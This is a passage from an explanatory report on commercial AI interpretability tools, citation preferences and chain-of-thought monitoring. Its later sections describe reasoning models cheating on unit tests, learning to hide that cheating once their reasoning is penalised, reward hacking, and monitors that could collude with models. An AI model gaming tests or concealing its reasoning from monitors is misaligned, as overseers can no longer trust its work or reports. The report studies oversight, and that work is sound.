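| DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task | Equal recall on exact matches, lower on partial ones |

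In the first comparison, Llama's activations contained enough information to find nearly all the personal data, but Llama couldn't use that information when Goodfire simply prompted it. The last comparison matters most to a buyer because DeBERTa, a much smaller model than Llama, did at least as well without any interpretability.

Goodfire itself advises against using probes for some purposes, but argues that they are more flexible. Once a company is running the second model, it can add a probe for a new kind of data at almost no extra cost and without affecting the existing probes. A fine-tuned model would need more training, which could damage what it already does well. Probes might therefore suit a firm with dozens of rules to enforce better than one that only wants to find phone numbers.

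Rakuten's requirements were harder to meet than those of the usual research tests. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train every detector on AI-generated messages instead of Rakuten's real ones. The real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal data. Probes that read raw activations lost much more of their accuracy than SAE probes did when they were applied to real messages. The raw-activation probes did better on English-only data, but most of Rakuten's customers write in Japanese.

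This result surprised Goodfire, because earlier studies had found that SAE features usually gave no advantage over raw activations and often performed worse on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had cut back its SAE research in March 2025 after similarly disappointing results. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference, including the Japanese text and its use of fewer features than most earlier work.

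The advantage may not extend far beyond this case. According to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detection, including detection of personal data.

An SAE probe is also supposed to be easier to explain, so an engineer could see whether it had learned to recognise addresses or merely the layout of the invented messages. Goodfire wrote that the features its probe relied on were "very interpretable", but left those results for a later publication. It had reported recall, F1, cost, performance by language and resistance to mislabelled training data, so explanation was the only benefit without a published measurement.

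Goodfire puts the savings at 15 to 500 times on its page for prospective customers, compared with 10 to 500 times in the research post.

### Monitoring Gemini and catching cheats

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect attempts to misuse Gemini for cyberattacks. Google has since put such probes into public versions of Gemini. Customers don't buy the probes or see their scores, but the probes have to work on whatever customers type.

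That requirement revealed that probes that worked on short prompts often failed on long ones, such as a conversation that includes an entire code repository. This can happen in at least two ways. If a probe averages its scores over the whole text, one dangerous paragraph in a long document barely changes the average. If it raises an alarm whenever any single token scores highly, a long text gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the rest. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.2% for a harmless text of 200 tokens and 63% for one of 100,000.

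Goodfire had the same difficulty with Rakuten and solved it by splitting messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens. That works for an address, which fits into one piece, but would work less well for a cyberattack whose separate steps look harmless.

Kramár and colleagues designed new kinds of probe that handled long texts better, and tested them on conversations with several turns and against people who kept adapting their prompts to avoid detection. The new designs weren't enough without varied training data. The simpler baseline was another language model instructed to look for misuse, and using both gave the best results for the money. A probe costs little to run because Gemini has already computed the activations, so it can check every conversation and send doubtful ones to the more expensive model. If it sent one conversation in fifty, the company would avoid 98% of the cost of having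 the expensive model check them all.

Goodfire has made a similar case for catching reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed. The researchers built a detector from simple invented coding examples, then looked for ordinary web text that activated it, and found a passage about manufacturers who design computer chips to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. This is better evidence that the detector responds to something like "gaming a measure" than its score on more code would have been.

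Even detection depends on what counts as reward hacking. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. Its examples included copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests. A company that didn't consider all of that cheating would get different scores from the same probe.

AI developers are now among the buyers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Goodfire turned down the acquisition offer. In November, Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI on monitoring and debugging training runs, as one of the four assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first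 phase of embedded assessments*.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

A probe can show that a concept is active in a model, but not where the model learned it. Two training-data attribution methods address that question in very different ways.

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if one example had been missing from training. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. For a training example z and an output y, the estimated effect of removing z is

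change in loss on y ≈ (1/n) ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training examples, ∇L is the direction in which the model's settings would have to move to change its loss on an example, and H describes how sharply the total loss curves. A positive result means that the model would have been less likely to produce y without z.

For a large language model, H is far too big to calculate exactly. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used approximations to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they searched only part of the training data. The true test of an influence estimate is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the results, which almost nobody can afford to do for a leading model. Smaller experiments have found that influence estimates for neural networks can differ considerably from the results of retraining.

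OLMoTrace avoids this calculation altogether. The non-profit research institute Ai2 released it in April 2025 for its Olmo models, whose training data anyone can download. It works more like a search engine:

1. It finds passages in the model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones, so that it doesn't highlight phrases such as "on the other hand".
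3. It retrieves documents that contain those passages and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole answer.

OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens in a few seconds. Ai2 warns that the documents it finds didn't necessarily cause the answer and aren't citations for it. Suppose Olmo writes that a museum opened in 1986, and the same sentence appears on 50 web pages. OLMoTrace may show ten of them, but removing any one from the training data would probably make no difference, because the other 49 would remain. If the model had learned the date from a French article instead, OLMoTrace wouldn't find that article, even if it strongly influenced the answer, because the wording wouldn't match.

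OLMoTrace is therefore best understood as a detection tool. A reader can check whether a sentence appears in the training data and get a definite answer. This is useful for finding copied text, or for learning that a strange claim came from a joke on a forum. Ai2 gave the tool away and continued to offer it with Olmo 3 in late 2025. The same feature would be hard to sell for most commercial models because their developers don't publish the training data.

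Olmo's openness also made a stronger test possible. Ai2 describes how Goodfire studied a stage of Olmo's training that uses preference data. This stage improved the model's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the problem to examples in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one didn't. Because Goodfire had the data, the training recipe and earlier versions of the model, it could change those examples and measure the effect, which a search for matching text can't do.

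The method also predicted changes that nobody had thought to test for. One group of examples made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. No safety team would have had a benchmark for this, so a tool that only scored known problems would have missed it.

### ProRata's division of payment

ProRata, founded by the American entrepreneur Bill Gross, uses attribution to decide who gets paid. It runs an AI search service called Gist that draws on articles from publishers who have signed up, and promises them half of the revenue. Gross told Wired in 2024 that the company's software could break an AI's output into components, work out where each came from and give every copyright holder a percentage. In September 2025 ProRata began offering publishers a version of the service for their own websites.

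ProRata appears to have described the calculation publicly only in these general terms, but the details matter a great deal. For example, an answer might contain four claims. Claims 1 and 2 come only from newspaper A, claim 3 comes from both newspaper A and newspaper B, and claim 4 comes only from newspaper B. The first three claims are 20 words each, and the fourth is 60.

| Rule | A's share | B's share |
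|---|---|---|
| Each claim counts equally | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Each word counts equally | 41.7% | 58.3% |

Both rules split claim 3 evenly, and both sets of shares add up to 100%. As with Shapley values in lending, the fact that the shares add up is not evidence that the division is right.

A tester could validate part of the calculation by putting an invented fact into one article and checking whether the software credits that article when the fact appears in an answer. She could also remove A's articles, run the search again and measure how much worse the answer becomes. This second test wouldn't show how much each paper contributed to claim 3, since removing either paper alone would leave the claim intact and suggest that neither had contributed. Averaging over different combinations of sources, as Shapley values do, would account for the overlap but require many more searches.

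Publishers and ProRata have to agree on whether a long claim deserves more money than a short one, or an investigation more than a sports result, because no experiment can settle that. They would need to know the rule to negotiate over it, and no independent test of ProRata's percentages appears to be public.

If the software compares answers with the articles Gist has retrieved, it can't credit writers whose work gave the underlying model its facts and style. To pay them, ProRata would need both a method closer to influence functions and access to training data that most AI companies keep secret.

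### Does revenue pay for basic research?

Companies that sell inspection tools say that customers help the science as well as the business. Goodfire says that work on real models gives it "empirical feedback". It also argues that its field wouldn't exist without basic research, and promises to keep investing in that research. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire plans to offer special prices and grants to safety researchers who want to use Silico.

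The argument about feedback has good support. Rakuten's ban on training with real messages led to a result that contradicted earlier research, and Gemini's long conversations revealed a weakness that tests on short prompts had missed. Both companies published what they found, and Goodfire's findings included the success of a simpler rival. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* also gave outsiders the SAEs behind Ember, so researchers could keep using them after the paid service closed.

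Goodfire has published research that casts doubt on the basis of its first product. SAEs seemed necessary because single neurons, the basic units of a network, appeared to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that ordinary design problems caused much of this mixing. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after standard design improvements, with the same model size and training data. A companion Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons in language models can be described concisely and their activity predicted. If these findings hold, researchers may often be able to interpret neurons directly, without an SAE.

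The evidence that revenue pays for this research is much weaker. The large sums on public record came from investors, who had put in $59 million before the $150 million round. They may expect future sales, but that doesn't show that customers are funding the research now. Google paid for the Gemini probes as part of running its own product, and the debugging of Olmo depended on data and models that a non-profit had given away.

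Customers also steer research towards results they can use. A company that needs to find addresses will pay for higher recall, but may have no reason to pay someone to check whether the features behind the detector are labelled correctly. Goodfire's neuron studies show that a company can still do such work while investors' money lasts, but not that it could fund the work from sales alone.

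## Do users and buyers reward accurate tools or convincing ones?

Rakuten could choose the better privacy detector because someone could count the addresses each one missed. Most people who read an AI answer have no similar way to measure its accuracy. In a large public collection of votes on AI search answers, people favoured extra citations about equally whether or not the cited pages supported the text. Researchers who voted on answers about scientific papers were more discerning. Developers use votes like these to rank and train models, so voters' preferences can influence the product.

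### How votes become rankings and rewards

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns votes between pairs of answers into a ranking. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, while a model whose strength is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and ranks the models by strength.

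Developers use the same formula in training, with a score for each answer in place of β. They train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people chose, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. If voters tend to pick answers with many links, the reward model will learn to give higher scores for links, even if developers didn't program it to count them. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the votes.

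Ando and Harada (2026) used this second method in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*. They showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. People most often chose medical statements. Language models chose sentences with numbers and sentences with names less often than people did, by up to 22.6% and 20.1% respectively.

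Training on the human choices raised agreement with people by 9.7% for one large model and 11.8% for a very small one that had started at chance, but slightly lowered it for two others. The choices only recorded where people want citations, so a model trained on them could put a link in the right place and still link to the wrong page.

### What voters liked in AI search answers

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where people put questions to two anonymous AI search systems and voted for the better answer. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, from users in 136 countries. To find out what voters liked, they added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

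log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = β_A − β_B + γz

Here z is the difference between the two answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and γ shows how strongly that difference goes with winning. For citations that supported their claims, γ was 0.285. For irrelevant ones it was 0.273. Between two otherwise equal models, a one-unit advantage in supporting citations would give a 57.1% chance of winning, and the same advantage in irrelevant citations would give 56.8%. (A unit is a step on a standardised scale and doesn't correspond to one extra citation.)

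This analysis is purely correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues point out. An AI model judged whether the pages supported the claims, and only for about 800 conversations. Voters also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of both kinds, so their apparent preference for irrelevant citations may partly reflect a preference for length. For some of the irrelevant citations, the claim differed only subtly from its source, so even a careful reader could have missed the difference.

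The number of citations affected votes most when people asked for analysis, and had no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. Links may have mattered less there because someone with a broken program can test the suggested fix. Reasoning models also cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet generally won more often. A company could therefore rise in this ranking by improving its model, without adding links.

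Voters' preferences for sources are harder to interpret. They tended to favour answers that cited programming sites, blogs and social media, and to reject those that cited Wikipedia. This may not always be poor judgement. In one example about sports news, the rejected answer cited a Wikipedia page that was less up to date than the news site cited by the other answer.

### Why researchers voted differently

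In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar contest on questions about scientific literature. The 102 researchers who voted each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Both models received the same passages from papers, and software removed bold text and bullet points from their answers.

The table shows γ for each feature, with the chance of winning that a one-unit advantage would give an otherwise equal model.

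| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| More supporting citations | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%) |
| Longer answer | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

The researchers rewarded good citations and penalised bad ones, and cared less about length. The third row isn't a perfect comparison, because Zhao and colleagues counted contradictory citations together with irrelevant ones. In Search Arena, contradictory citations had no significant effect on their own.

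Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons in August 2026. They added 169 comparisons from *ResearchQA* (2025), a dataset of scholarly questions with judgements by 31 PhD-level annotators. The annotators in both datasets had access to the cited sources. Besides the number of citations, Hou and colleagues measured their variety:

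variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. An answer that cites one paper three times and another once scores 0.81.

In both datasets, people preferred fewer but more varied citations. The figures below show the percentage-point change in the chance of winning for an increase of one standard deviation.

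| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

A mismatched citation appears in the text but not in the reference list, or the reverse. Readers can spot this without opening the sources, so the penalty doesn't show that readers checked whether the sources supported the claims. The ResearchQA figures are also uncertain because they come from few comparisons and only one pair of AI models.

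Hou and colleagues found that the researchers who vote on SciArena disliked extra citations, while the original analysis of the same website found a slight liking for them. The two results can be reconciled because Hou and colleagues held citation variety and answer length constant, and an answer that gains citations without gaining variety is usually citing the same papers again. Their result may therefore mean that voters dislike repetition but would still welcome a new and relevant source.

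Differences in expertise and task could explain why the researchers and the Search Arena public disagreed about irrelevant citations. A specialist who sees "Li et al. 2025" may know at once whether that paper belongs there, while most readers learn very little from a numbered link. A question about the state of a research field is partly a request for sources, but only about a fifth of Search Arena's questions were simple factual ones, and others asked for recommendations or creative writing.

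The researchers' training may also have made them pay more attention to citations than they would at work. No study has given the same answers to both groups, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

### What AI judges prefer

Human votes are expensive, so developers often have AI models choose between answers instead. The best AI judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, matched the researchers' choice only 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

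Hou and colleagues gave their comparisons to four open models, none of which could look up the sources. All four favoured varied citations more than SciArena's researchers did. Three also strongly favoured longer answers, which the researchers didn't. Length had almost no effect on the judgements of the fourth, Skywork, the only one built as a reward model, but it penalised extra citations much more than people did. None of the four significantly penalised mismatched citations, although human annotators did.

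Hou and colleagues then deliberately damaged the reference lists. When they scrambled the words in the titles or gave wrong publication years, every judge became less likely to choose the answer, by 6 to 20 percentage points. When they swapped the web addresses, so that each title linked to the wrong page, preference fell by only 2 to 4 points, and for two judges the change wasn't significant. The judges were small or medium-sized open models, and a stronger judge that could open the links might do much better.

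### Length, confidence and random links

Experiments can change one feature of an answer at a time to test its effect, while votes show only which features are associated with winning. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some participants saw explanations of different lengths, written in confident or doubtful language. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer.

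Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the chance that a person rates a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one, which is 50% for someone who is guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of the model's confidence, a difference too small to matter. The same measure was 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities on the standard version of the task.

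Confident wording also raised people's ratings, which would be useful if models sounded confident only when they had reason to. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this benefit by selecting cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and people judged the answers more accurately in those cases. They didn't test a system that adjusts its wording to its confidence as it answers.

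Training can push models toward overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality, so a chatbot trained on those scores can be rewarded for sounding sure. The paper proposes two remedies. One includes confidence scores in the reward model's training so that it learns when confidence is justified, and the other adjusts each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error without hurting performance. Damani and colleagues later got a similar result by rewarding accurate confidence directly, so it seems developers can fix the bias if they choose to measure it.

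Citations can raise trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a search for the answer, and others got random links from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although random links raised trust less than relevant ones did. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

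People checked a link in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10%), and checking meant only holding the mouse over the link to see its address. When people checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations (7.6 out of 10, compared with 7.7). This suggests that even a quick look can remove undeserved trust, but it doesn't prove it, because people who were already suspicious were probably more likely to look.

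### Products whose quality buyers never learn

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is a common example. If a mechanic replaces a working part, the driver gets back a car that runs well and never learns that she wasted her money.

An explanation of a loan refusal is a credence good for the applicant, meaning that she can't judge its quality even after reading it. A reasoning panel is also a credence good for someone who can't solve the problem herself, and a citation becomes one for a reader who never opens the link.

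There is little economic theory about AI explanations specifically. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, modelled a market with two firms, such as lenders that use AI to make decisions. The firms decide how much to explain, then set their quality, then their prices. A customer's benefit from choosing a firm is

u = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

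V is the product's basic value, q is its quality, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is what she loses if the explanation doesn't suit her. It depends on the distance between the explanation she needs (x) and the kind the firm's method gives (e), and on how much a poor fit matters (t). The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for a full one. A lender that explains six of the eight factors behind a refusal has a higher ξ than one that explains two. Each firm's profit is its price times its market share, minus the cost of quality, βq².

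Fuller explanations help customers, but they also make the firms more alike. When explanations are full (ξ = 1), customers have no reason to prefer one firm's method, so the firms compete harder on price. If a regulator requires full explanations, both firms can lose money and may leave the market, which also harms customers.

Without regulation, the firms hold something back. If they use different methods and customers choose mainly by explanation, both firms settle at

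ξ = 1 − 1/(36βt)

or about 94% of a full explanation when βt is 0.5. They do this even though the model assumes that explaining more costs nothing.

The paper's title is more alarming than its results. Mohammadi and colleagues also find that a well-chosen mandatory level of explanation leaves society at least as well off as making explanations optional. The harm comes from requiring full explanations in markets that can't sustain them.

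The model also doesn't account for false explanations. In it, customers know each firm's quality and price before they choose, and ξ measures how much a firm explains, whether or not the explanation is true. If we add an extra cost k for making explanations faithful, and customers can't tell the difference, a firm that pays k earns k less profit. Its market share stays the same because it depends on the firm's quality, price, method and level of explanation, none of which has changed. Each firm therefore earns more by not paying k, whatever its rival does.

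### When checking pays

The result changes if some customers can tell an accurate tool from a convincing one. Suppose each customer brings in £1,000 of profit a year and accuracy costs £50 per customer. Accuracy pays for itself if more than 5% of customers would notice its absence and leave. A supplier of invoice software will easily pass that threshold, but the supplier of a bank's refusal letters may never reach it.

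Buyers are most likely to reward accuracy when they learn the right answer soon afterwards, use the tool often enough to see a pattern, and are themselves harmed by mistakes. Expertise can substitute for some of these conditions, as it may have done for SciArena's researchers. Most participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues had none of these advantages. On multiple-choice questions, they did about as well as the model whose answers they read, and when they overruled it, they were right only a third of the time.

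In a market, a few careful customers can protect the rest, because a company that loses them has a reason to improve the product for everyone. Votes give careful people less influence. Imagine two equally good answers, one of which has extra links to irrelevant pages. Suppose that people who don't check prefer the padded answer 57% of the time, while those who check choose it only 10% of the time. If 10% of voters check, the padded answer wins with

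0.9 × 57% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 52%

of the vote, and a model trained on the result will learn to add links. If 20% check, it gets about 48% and loses. The result flips when roughly 15% of voters check.

Developers can raise that share by choosing who votes and what they see. Hou and colleagues recommend giving voters clear criteria for judging citations, along with tools that show the relevant passage of each source. They also recommend letting AI judges open the sources. *ResearchQA* makes grading somewhat less subjective by using checklists drawn partly from published survey articles, including items on whether an answer cites a specific paper. A judge can quickly check whether the citation is there, but would still have to read the paper to know whether the answer describes it correctly.

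## Does selling these tools weaken their use for internal oversight?

A developer that trains a chatbot on customers' votes might also teach it, deliberately or by accident, to write reasoning that customers like. Staff who read that reasoning to look for misconduct could then no longer trust it. Experiments show that training can do this kind of damage, but in the cases companies have reported, the cause was mostly faulty software rather than an attempt to please customers. Commercial secrecy has done clearer harm to outside researchers, who can't read the evidence that companies keep. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken oversight even if companies had never sold products that display reasoning.

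### Penalising bad thoughts

The best-known experiment on this kind of training is in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI gave a reasoning model partly written software and told it to make the code pass all its unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. The model sometimes cheated, for example by making the software skip the tests, and often wrote its plan in its chain of thought with phrases such as "Let's hack".

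A second model, GPT-4o, looked for cheating and caught far more of it when it could read the first model's chain of thought as well as its actions. OpenAI then tried giving the first model a lower reward during training whenever GPT-4o flagged its reasoning.

This can backfire. Suppose that passing the tests adds 1 point, a flag subtracts 0.8 points, and the model can pass honestly 40% of the time.

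| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Cheating and writing about it | 0.2 |
| Cheating without writing about it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes open cheating less rewarding than honest work, but silent cheating is still the most rewarding. Raising the penalty doesn't change this, because it applies only to what the model writes.

OpenAI's model behaved much like this. It cheated less than a model trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly, but GPT-4o missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one case the model wrote about possible causes of a bug, then replaced the test's check with a command that does nothing. In this part of the experiment, GPT-4o could see only the model's reasoning, so a monitor that also read the code might have caught the change.

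Google has reported a similar effect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the Gemini 4 Argon safety report, which describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any product. The training put direct pressure on the model's reasoning, and the share of its cheating that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

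These results support hiding raw reasoning from customers. If customers could read it, the company would have a reason to train away rude or alarming passages. The short-term benefits would make this more tempting, since *CoT Monitoring*, the paper on OpenAI's experiment, reports that light pressure made agents more capable and better behaved. OpenAI recommends showing customers a summary written by a separate model, which the company can polish without changing the original reasoning.

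The separation works only if customers' reactions to the summary don't affect the training of the reasoning model. If customers prefer answers with reassuring summaries, and the developer rewards the reasoning model based on their votes, the model could learn to write reasoning that produces reassuring summaries. Some of the pressure on its reasoning would then return.

### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

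Reasoning hidden from customers can still reach the software that grades a model in training. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describes several such cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed the reasoning to the grading software in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

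An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because its priorities on avoiding this were unclear.

Redwood Research thinks that Anthropic would probably have found the 8% error by inspecting exactly what the grading software received in 100 random cases. If 8% of cases are faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none of them is

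0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would miss an error affecting 0.01% of cases about 99% of the time. For rarer errors, developers could use software to change only the chain of thought in many cases and see whether the reward changes.

The two most recent errors were technical mistakes, not product decisions. Redwood Research speculates that several teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. Commercial pressure to release a better model quickly might make such mistakes more likely, but that pressure has little to do with selling explanations.

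Redwood Research's post is out of date where it also praises OpenAI for apparently keeping this kind of pressure off its models' reasoning. OpenAI later built a system to detect accidental grading of reasoning, scanned its past training runs and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

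OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little damage. Graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar monitorability score. The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

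The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scores, and the grader marks down only those. The affected share of all attempts would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, but this is what its percentages multiply to.) The model might learn to stop mentioning its desire for power while its reasoning about everything else stayed the same, so its monitorability score wouldn't change. The reviewer considers an outcome of this general kind unlikely, at perhaps 3%. It would matter mainly because the company would lose a warning about the model's goals. The reasoning would probably still reveal an actual attempt to do harm.

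### When training the answer changes the reasoning

Customers' preferences about answers could also affect the reasoning. The same model usually writes both, so training it to write polite, confident answers might make its reasoning more polished too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Claude writes down less of its reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely for this sort of reason. He notes that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, and sometimes does its thinking in the answer. He doubts that the accidental exposures were the main cause.

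This seems the most plausible way for commercial training to damage oversight, because every company trains its assistants to write answers people like. But Greenblatt offers it as a guess, and the researchers who have observed this kind of spillover weren't necessarily rewarding what customers prefer. An experiment could train one copy of a model only on whether its answers are correct and another also on customers' votes, then test how well a monitor detects misconduct in each.

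Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reward reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. Their method doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't directly learning to satisfy one. It worked even on a model they had previously trained against a monitor.

### What outsiders can't check

AI companies hide their models' reasoning largely to stop rivals from copying it, but this also prevents researchers and customers from checking it for misconduct. A bank that uses an OpenAI model as an agent can't check the model's raw reasoning for signs of cheating, although OpenAI can. *Beyond Training* (2026), which lists what AI companies let outsiders observe, describes monitoring by OpenAI's customers as limited for this reason.

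The restriction also affects AI companies' own research. When OpenAI compared its models' monitorability with that of other companies' models in December 2025, it used only outside models with full reasoning available. These were Kimi K2 Thinking, a small DeepSeek model and the ten-month-old Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI used because Anthropic had switched to summaries with its next generation. In this case, offering reasoning as a product feature helped outside researchers until Anthropic withdrew it.

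Guan and colleagues have since released most of the datasets from OpenAI's evaluations, along with code for calculating the scores. Other developers can use these to test their own models, and anyone can test an open model. But outsiders can't fully repeat the tests on GPT-5.4, because the monitor has to read that model's raw reasoning.

A company can instead let outsiders review its evidence, but they may not get everything they need. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's accident, OpenAI shared a draft of its post, discussed it with the reviewers and added answers to their most important questions. However, it didn't say how much reinforcement learning the models had received, which the Redwood reviewer calls "commercially sensitive". Without that figure, he couldn't work out whether even a very weak pressure had acted on enough text to matter. He found the post reasonable if he trusted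 OpenAI to fill the gaps honestly, but not if he assumed the company had chosen its evidence to reassure people.

Companies could disclose more about monitoring without publishing the raw reasoning text that rivals want. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, each with a measure that developers could report. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm, and it might fail to do so because it is too weak or because it colludes with the model. If several measures get worse at once, the earliest broken condition indicates where monitoring first failed. These measures would help outsiders compare models over time, but someone would still need access to the raw text to verify the reported figures.

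### Has effort moved from oversight to features?

A company with full access to its models' reasoning could still neglect oversight by moving its researchers to customer features. OpenAI's posts about its monitoring and Redwood Research's two posts don't include staff numbers, budgets or accounts from employees who had changed jobs, which would be direct evidence of this. The published work therefore provides no direct evidence that features have taken people or money from oversight, but it doesn't rule this out either.

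Companies still use the tools internally. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI reads chains of thought to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour in its reasoning models and in the agents its staff use. OpenAI has also added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the existing safety reports for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has promised to report these results for future reasoning models as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy.

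Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview with interpretability tools, including ones that translate a model's activations into words. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by the commentator akulakov, describes a case from Anthropic's report in which a translation suggested that the model was thinking about what a grader would check, although its chain of thought didn't mention this. The translation is itself an explanation and could be plausible without being faithful, so the mismatch doesn't prove hidden deception, though akulakov treats it as proof. The translation is still useful for oversight because it gives staff a specific suspicion to test.

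Commercial products can also help with internal oversight. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* used 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio to run automated checks on Gemini's thoughts and responses. Many of the apparent problems were probably false alarms, but the prompts were real requests, which may include cases that invented tests miss. Industry money also supports outside research. Goodfire partly funded *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a study of how badly designed rewards can make models harder to monitor.

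A company can neglect internal oversight even when no product competes for its attention. Redwood Research says that preserving monitorability wasn't a top priority for Anthropic when Anthropic made its errors, because its risk assessment didn't rely much on reading the chain of thought. OpenAI relied on it more heavily. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI had no promising backup when its GPT-6 Astra model proved harder to monitor, although the company was investing in other methods. Goodfire later agreed to help OpenAI monitor training runs, one example of a commercial supplier adding to internal oversight.

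### How monitorable are current models?

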